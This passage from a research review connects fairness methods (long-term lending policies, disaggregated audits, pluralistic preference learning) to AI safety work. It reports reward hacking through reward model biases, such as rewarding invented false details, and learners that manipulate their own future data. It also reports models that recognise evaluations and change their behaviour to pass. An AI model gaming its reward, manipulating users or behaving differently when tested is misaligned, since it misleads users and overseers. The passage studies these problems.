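After one year, group A is at 66% and group B is at 58%. The shares settle where *q*′ = *q*, which gives *q* = *u*/(*u* + *d*), or 75% for A and 50% for B. This result does not depend on the starting share, so group B would end up at 50% even if it had started at 90%. A bank that wants lasting equality has to change the chances of moving up or down. For example, if small starter loans raised group B's *u* to 0.3, it would also settle at 75%.

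Each group in the example is a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the present one. Rateike, Valera and Forré (2023), in *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems*, the paper from the 2023 workshop, used Markov chains to choose lending policies. Their states are credit scores. For someone in group *s*, the chance of moving from score *x* to score *k* is

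*P*(*k* | *x*, *s*) = Σ *g*(*k* | *x*, *d*, *y*, *s*) π(*d* | *x*, *s*) ℓ(*y* | *x*, *s*),

where the sum runs over the possible decisions *d* (lend or refuse) and outcomes *y* (able to repay or not). The policy π gives the chance of each decision, ℓ the chance of each outcome, and *g* the chance that the person's score then becomes *k*. The bank controls only π, but π affects how the whole population moves.

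Rateike and colleagues define a fair long-run state, such as one in which both groups have the same distribution of credit scores. They then search for a fixed policy that has this state as its stationary distribution, which means the distribution stops changing once the population reaches it. They also require that people can eventually move from any score to any other and that this movement does not follow a regular cycle. A standard theorem then guarantees that the population approaches the fair state from any starting point.

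They tested the method in simulations based on American credit data, with two racial groups and four score bands. The bank had to maximize profit while giving people who would repay a loan nearly the same chance of getting one in both groups. The population converged to the same state from ten random starting points. A comparison policy enforced fairness at every step by lending to everyone. The long-term policy became equally fair and earned only slightly less than a policy that ignored fairness. But early results could be misleading, because a policy meant to maximize people's ability to repay was fairer than the profit-seeking one for about 40 steps and then became highly unfair.

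The guarantee holds only if the policy maker knows *g* and it stays constant. The credit data were a single snapshot, so Rateike and colleagues had to assume how loans change scores. Sometimes no policy can reach the chosen state, so the policy maker has to redefine the goal.

A bank never finds out whether the people it rejected would have repaid. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) addresses this gap in the data. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025) proposes a different target, that people's qualifications should improve by the same average amount in each group. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) covers monitors that estimate a system's fairness while it is running. These monitors could catch a policy whose early results were misleading.

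### Systems that shift their own data

In the lending method, people choose the state the population should move towards. Safety researchers worry about systems that find, by themselves, a state that raises their score. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) considers a news recommender scored on how well it predicts what users will click. Its designers want it to raise its score only by predicting better, but it can also do so by making its users more predictable, for instance by driving away those whose tastes are hard to guess.

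In one small test, a learner has to predict two numbers, and deliberately predicting one wrongly makes the other easier to predict later. Learners trained in the ordinary way did not exploit this. Population-based training, which runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst with copies of the best, often produced learners that did, because those that had made their own future easier got the best scores. The measure of success was the same in both cases. Moving learners among copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from changes it had made, solved the problem in the small tests but not in a simulated news recommender.

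A system's own actions can also create the new situation in which its goal produces bad results. Shah and colleagues rewarded an agent for chopping trees, which grew back faster when more were standing. As the agent became skilled, it usually cut down every tree and then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some.

Krueger and colleagues did not think all such shifts were harmful. A collision warning changes its own data by preventing crashes, which is its purpose. Rateike and colleagues likewise use the shift as a tool. But their profit-maximizing bank has an incentive much like the one that worries Krueger and colleagues, because its long-run profit depends on the kind of borrowers its decisions produce. The fairness constraint limits the gap between groups, but it would not stop the bank from making both groups more profitable in ways the borrowers would not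 endorse.

The same question arises for chatbots. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training a language model partly on users' "Love" reactions to the Meta AI chatbot's answers. A model trained this way could in principle raise its score by changing its users' preferences. The method also uses reward models for helpfulness and safety, but neither is designed to measure such a change.

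Performative prediction is the study of predictions that change what they predict. According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), its aim is to find models that work well on the data they bring about. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) adds outside causes, because in practice a population usually responds to a model while also changing for other reasons.

### What the fairness tests need

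The fairness tests depend on information that safety researchers often lack. Schrouff and colleagues knew which groups to compare and had labelled cases from Colombia. Even hospitals often lack such labels. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) describes a hypothetical system that was found to be equally accurate for both sexes at a children's hospital and is then used at a general hospital. The general hospital needs a new audit, but expert labels are expensive, so it may have to estimate accuracy without them.

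For a future AI agent, there may be no data from the new situation, and the first failure could be too serious to learn from. There is also no ready-made list of possible goals to check, as there is of age groups. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that an agent trained where two goals lead to the same behaviour may pursue the wrong goal elsewhere. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) propose dividing people's intentions into many specific requirements and testing whether the agent also meets requirements it wasn't trained on. They calculate how much independent testing this takes, but leave open how to choose requirements that capture what people want.

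The tests also need a causal graph. Schrouff and colleagues could use medical knowledge to draw theirs, such as the fact that a skin disease affects a photograph and not the reverse. But they called the graphs purely illustrative, and the one for intensive care left out the reason for admission, which influences nearly everything else but was missing from the data. Safety researchers know much less about how training gives a large language model its goals. Barzdukas and colleagues describe the science of how such models generalize as "still in its infancy".

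## Evaluation, preference learning and agents

The usual fairness audit is a disaggregated evaluation, which reports a model's performance separately for each group and treats any gap as a sign of unfairness. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that such an evaluation can mislead even when the data represent the population well and the model predicts as well as any model could. Awa Dieng and Sanmi Koyejo are among the paper's 15 authors.

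### When equal accuracy misleads

Suppose the best possible model for diagnosing a disease is right in 90% of clear cases and 60% of borderline ones, whichever group the patient belongs to. In the first group 80% of cases are clear, so the model's accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 84%. In the second group only 40% are clear, so its accuracy is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 72%. An auditor would find a 12-point gap, even though the model is equally accurate for both groups within each type of case.

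No model can do better with the same information, so a developer could close the gap only by making the model worse for the first group. For instance, the developer could let its accuracy on that group's clear cases fall from 90% to 75%. Both groups would then score 72% and pass the audit, but the model would get 25% of the first group's clear cases wrong and only 10% of the second group's. Better information would help more. If an extra medical test raised accuracy on borderline cases to 80% in both groups, the original model would reach 88% in the first group and 84% in the second.

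Pfohl and colleagues draw causal graphs like those in the 2022 study of fairness transfer, but compare groups instead of hospitals. Each graph represents one reason the groups' data differ, and that reason determines which factors would explain a gap between the groups in the best model's performance. In the table, a factor explains the gap if the gap disappears once both groups have the same mix of that factor. The risk score is the model's estimate of how likely the outcome is.

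| How the groups differ | What explains the gap if the model is not told the group | What explains it if the model is told |
|---|---|---|
| Different inputs, but the same inputs carry the same risk | Inputs or risk score | Inputs or risk score |
| The outcome is more common in one group, but looks the same in both | True outcome | Risk score |
| The same inputs carry different risks | None of the three | Risk score |
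| The outcome is equally common, but looks different in each group | None of the three | Risk score |

The best model does not guarantee equal performance across groups in any of these situations. In the last three, using group membership as an input should improve the model's predictions, which complicates the intuition that a fair model ignores such traits.

The remedy that Pfohl and colleagues propose is a controlled comparison. For a group *a*, they take the model's average performance in that group and subtract its average over the whole population, reweighted to have the group's mix of some control variable *V*:

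*T*ₐ = E[*m* | *A* = *a*] − *M*ₐ,

where *m* is the performance measure, *A* is group membership and *M*ₐ is the reweighted average. In the diagnosis example, *V* is whether a case is clear or borderline. The original model gives *T* = 0 for both groups, because the mix of cases explains the whole gap. For the model that the developer made worse, and with groups of equal size, *T* is −4 points for the first group and +4 for the second. The controlled comparison thus catches the unequal treatment that the ordinary audit missed.

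Simulations of each situation generally matched the theory. Pfohl and colleagues also used American census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 and whether they had public health insurance. They defined groups by race and ethnicity. In the insurance task, giving the model each person's group improved predictions for nearly every group, and differences in the inputs did not generally explain the gaps between groups. In the income task, the improvement was smaller and differences in the inputs explained more of the gaps. Nobody knows the true causal graph for these data, so the comparisons can provide evidence against one explanation but cannot prove another.

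A bad model can also pass the controlled comparison. If the diagnostic model were right in only 60% of borderline cases because its developers had collected too few of them, *T* would still be zero, and most of the harm would fall on the second group. Pfohl and colleagues therefore recommend using the method alongside ordinary disaggregated evaluation. Both methods can fail when people are missing from the data, unless the auditor makes explicit assumptions about who is missing and why. The analysis also assumes that accurate prediction serves the group's interests. Accurate predictions of illness help patients if a clinic uses them to offer treatment, but not if an insurer uses them to refuse cover.

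Small groups add a statistical problem. With 20 patients, an accuracy of 84% has a margin of error of about 16 points, which is larger than the gap in the example. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) shows that standard audits of small groups often flag differences that are essentially noise, while fixed thresholds miss real disparities in larger groups. He proposes a test that adapts to group size and identifies groups too small to support any conclusion.

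### Questions designed to cause failure

A chatbot's answer to a medical question can be harmful even if it is correct. Dieng also co-authored a 2024 study in *Nature Medicine*, with Stephen Pfohl and others, on health equity harms in language models. The team assembled seven sets of questions, many of them adversarial, meaning likely to draw out biased answers. Physicians, health equity experts and members of the public then rated answers from Med-PaLM 2, Google's medical language model.

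Safety red-teaming works in much the same way, and the failure rates from either method do not show how often a system fails in ordinary use. But a safety red-teamer commonly plays someone who wants help with an attack, whereas a patient can ask in good faith a question based on a false belief about race and biology. The harm then comes from an answer that does not correct the belief. Raters may disagree about whether such an answer is biased, so the study used people with different backgrounds.

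### How a minority's preference can vanish

Human judgements also shape a chatbot during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The developer then fits a reward model, which, as *Population-Proportional Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, gives each alternative a single numerical score. A standard choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers A to B:

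*P*(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)).

Fitting means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. If 70% of people chose A, the best fit sets this probability to 0.7, which requires

*r*_A − *r*_B = ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85.

In the last step, the developer trains the language model to produce answers with high scores. A model that only maximizes reward gives everyone A, so the 30% who prefer B never get it. The same would happen if only 51% preferred A, because A would still score higher.

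In practice, developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the model's original behaviour. If this training works perfectly, it gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability multiplied by e^(*r*/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If A and B started out equally likely, the model answers A 70% of the time when β = 1 and 99.98% of the time when β = 0.1. How often the minority's answer appears therefore depends heavily on the strength of the penalty.

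A single score also discards information that a fairness audit would need. The gap would still be 0.85 if everyone wavered and chose A seven times in ten, with no minority at all. If the 30% were mostly older patients, the scores would not show it. An answer that most users dislike can also get the higher score if the people who like it are over-represented among the raters.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers commonly frame alignment in terms of one universal reward function. *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models* (Shapira, Xiong and Singh) calls the outcome a "majoritarian compromise" that can marginalize minority views. According to *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025), this compromise may not even serve people well on average. One reason is that a choice between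 two answers does not directly record how strongly a person prefers one to the other. If A is worth one point more than B to 70% of people and five points less to the other 30%, giving everyone A instead of B lowers average well-being by 0.8 points.

One proposed solution is to learn several reward functions instead of one. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues fit a distribution of reward functions, each of which would train a different version of the model. In the example, 70% of the reward functions would favour A and 30% B. Three of the four authors, Daniel Halpern, Itai Shapira and Ariel Procaccia, are also in the programme of the 2026 workshop that Tang and colleagues organized.

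A system can represent a minority's preference without giving most of that minority the answer they want. Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A and 30% prefer B. If the system gave A to a random 70% of people and B to the rest, only 58% would get the answer they preferred (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), compared with 70% if everyone got A. To do better, the system has to find out who wants which answer, and that can require the kind of personal information that raised concerns at the 2022 workshop on privacy. Proportional representation is also a poor rule for dangerous requests. If 5% of raters liked answers that explained how to make a weapon, few people would want a chatbot to give such answers 5% of the time.

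### Rewards for things nobody wanted

In the 70% example, the reward model fits the ratings perfectly, and the unfairness comes from how it combines them. Safety researchers also worry about reward models that learn to reward something hardly any rater wanted. A language model trained on the scores from such a reward model can earn a high reward with bad answers, a problem called reward hacking.

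In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, a paper at the 2026 workshop, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) searched automatically for these errors in Skywork-V2-8B, which then led a standard ranking of reward models. They had language models rewrite answers to add one feature, such as a closing "Hope this helps!", while changing as little else as possible. They measured the reward model's bias towards the feature as the average difference in score between the two versions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, standing in for human judges, also chose between the versions. A feature counted as a bias if the reward model gave higher scores on average to answers with it but Claude preferred the version without it.

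To find features to test, a language model examined scored answers and suggested what the favoured ones had in common. The program kept the most promising suggestions, prompted for variations and repeated the process over five rounds. One line of suggestions began with a single answer that contained a typo. The reward model gave lower scores for spelling errors and doubled words, but higher scores for extra spaces. Triple spaces between words raised the score by 0.41, although the judge preferred the triple-spaced version only 3% of the time.

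The search covered 20 topics and produced 17 candidate biases in seven of them. Ten held up on new prompts for both the reward model and the judge. A follow-up test of a feature that Wang and colleagues wrote themselves found a more serious problem. When users asked about events that had never happened, adding specific false details raised the reward model's score by 2.52 on average, but the judge preferred those answers only 16% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 2.52 means that people would be predicted to prefer the answers with invented details about 93% of the time.

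Some preferences appeared only for certain kinds of request. Across a broad mixture of 512 prompts, the reward model favoured only one of seven formatting features, bold text. On 64 requests for how-to guides, it also strongly favoured lists. An overall average would have hidden the preference for lists, just as overall accuracy can hide a failure in one group.

The method resembles the causal approach to fairness, but Wang and colleagues use "bias" to mean any consistent and undesirable preference, and none of their 17 candidates concerns the treatment of a social group. The same method could show whether a reward model gives lower scores to answers written in a minority dialect.

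Their evidence is limited because the prompts were synthetic, the judge was a language model, and they tested reward models from only one family. *One Bias After Another* (2026) looked at five reward models, three of them from Skywork, and found that biases towards long, flattering and overconfident answers persist. Wang and colleagues point out that a language model may never learn some of the biases they found. For example, a model that almost never writes triple spaces will almost never be rewarded for them in training.

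### Agents that affect one another

A well-trained agent can still contribute to a bad outcome when it interacts with other agents. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), another paper from the workshop, tests this with scenarios based on six classic games. In one, a Prisoner's Dilemma, the defence ministers of two rival states each decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or build them faster. Each state does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does, but if both accelerate, both end up worse off than if they had held back.

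Cobben and colleagues built the test from 1,612 entries in a database of AI risks. GPT-5.1 classified 604 of them as involving strategic interaction and wrote a scenario for each game that fitted an entry. After filtering, 1,535 scenarios remained in the latest version of the paper. Fifteen models, most of them released in 2025, then chose an action for each side without communicating. A pair of choices counted as a success if it gave the two players the highest total payoff.

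| Game | What makes it hard | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Each player gains by not cooperating | 47% |
| Battle of the Sexes | Both want to match, but prefer different options | 47% |
| Stag Hunt | Cooperating pays best, but only if the other player does too | 57% |
| Chicken | Both suffer badly if neither gives way | 77% |
| Coordination | Both must pick the same option | 80% |
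| No Conflict | The best choice for each is best for both | 100% |

The overall average success rate was 61%, with models ranging from 33% for Qwen3 30B to 87% for Claude 4.5 Opus. Some models' results varied widely between games. Grok 4.1 Fast, for example, succeeded in 88% of Coordination scenarios but only 2% of Prisoner's Dilemmas. When Cobben and colleagues added numerical payoffs to the stories, success in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken fell by 10.6 points on average, perhaps because the numbers made the models treat a moral problem as a contest.

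Changing the rules of the game often helped. A trusted mediator who privately recommended an action to each player raised the average success of six models by 31 points. But in Chicken, models often drove straight when they learned that the other player would swerve. Binding contracts raised the rate of mutual crashes from 6% to 38%, and messages between the players raised it to 26%.

The benchmark measures success by the players' total payoff, so an outcome worth 3 points to each player scores the same as one worth 5 to one and 1 to the other. Cobben and colleagues checked two alternatives that give weight to the worse-off player, and all three measures picked the same best outcomes in 90% of scenarios, differing only in Chicken. They also deliberately chose games in which both players have the same options and payoffs, so the benchmark leaves out unequal power, a central concern of fairness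 research. It also leaves out third parties, so if two companies' agents raised their joint profit by fixing prices, that would count as a success however much their customers lost.

Interaction can also correct an agent's faults. In the hospital debates in *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, two agents negotiated for three rounds over how to allocate intensive-care beds, ventilators and other resources among eight patients. One agent followed an ethical framework, and in some trials the other was instructed to favour certain demographic groups over patients with greater medical need. Neither agent's own allocation was ethically adequate, but their joint allocation could meet fairness criteria that neither would have met alone. The ethical agent reduced its opponent's bias but did not eliminate it. The experiments used two open-weight models and invented patients, so they do not establish how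 such negotiations would go in a real hospital, but they suggest that auditing each agent separately can miss fair outcomes as well as harmful ones.

All these experiments are staged, and a model that detects this might behave better than usual. Cobben and colleagues used another model to search the written reasoning of ten models for signs that they had recognized the test and changed their behaviour to pass it. Such signs appeared in 0.34% of samples on average and in at most 2% for any model, though a model could recognize a test without writing that down. Fairness tests usually rely on the assumption that a model does not react to being tested. However, recent system cards, the reports developers publish with new models, describe models that recognize evaluations.
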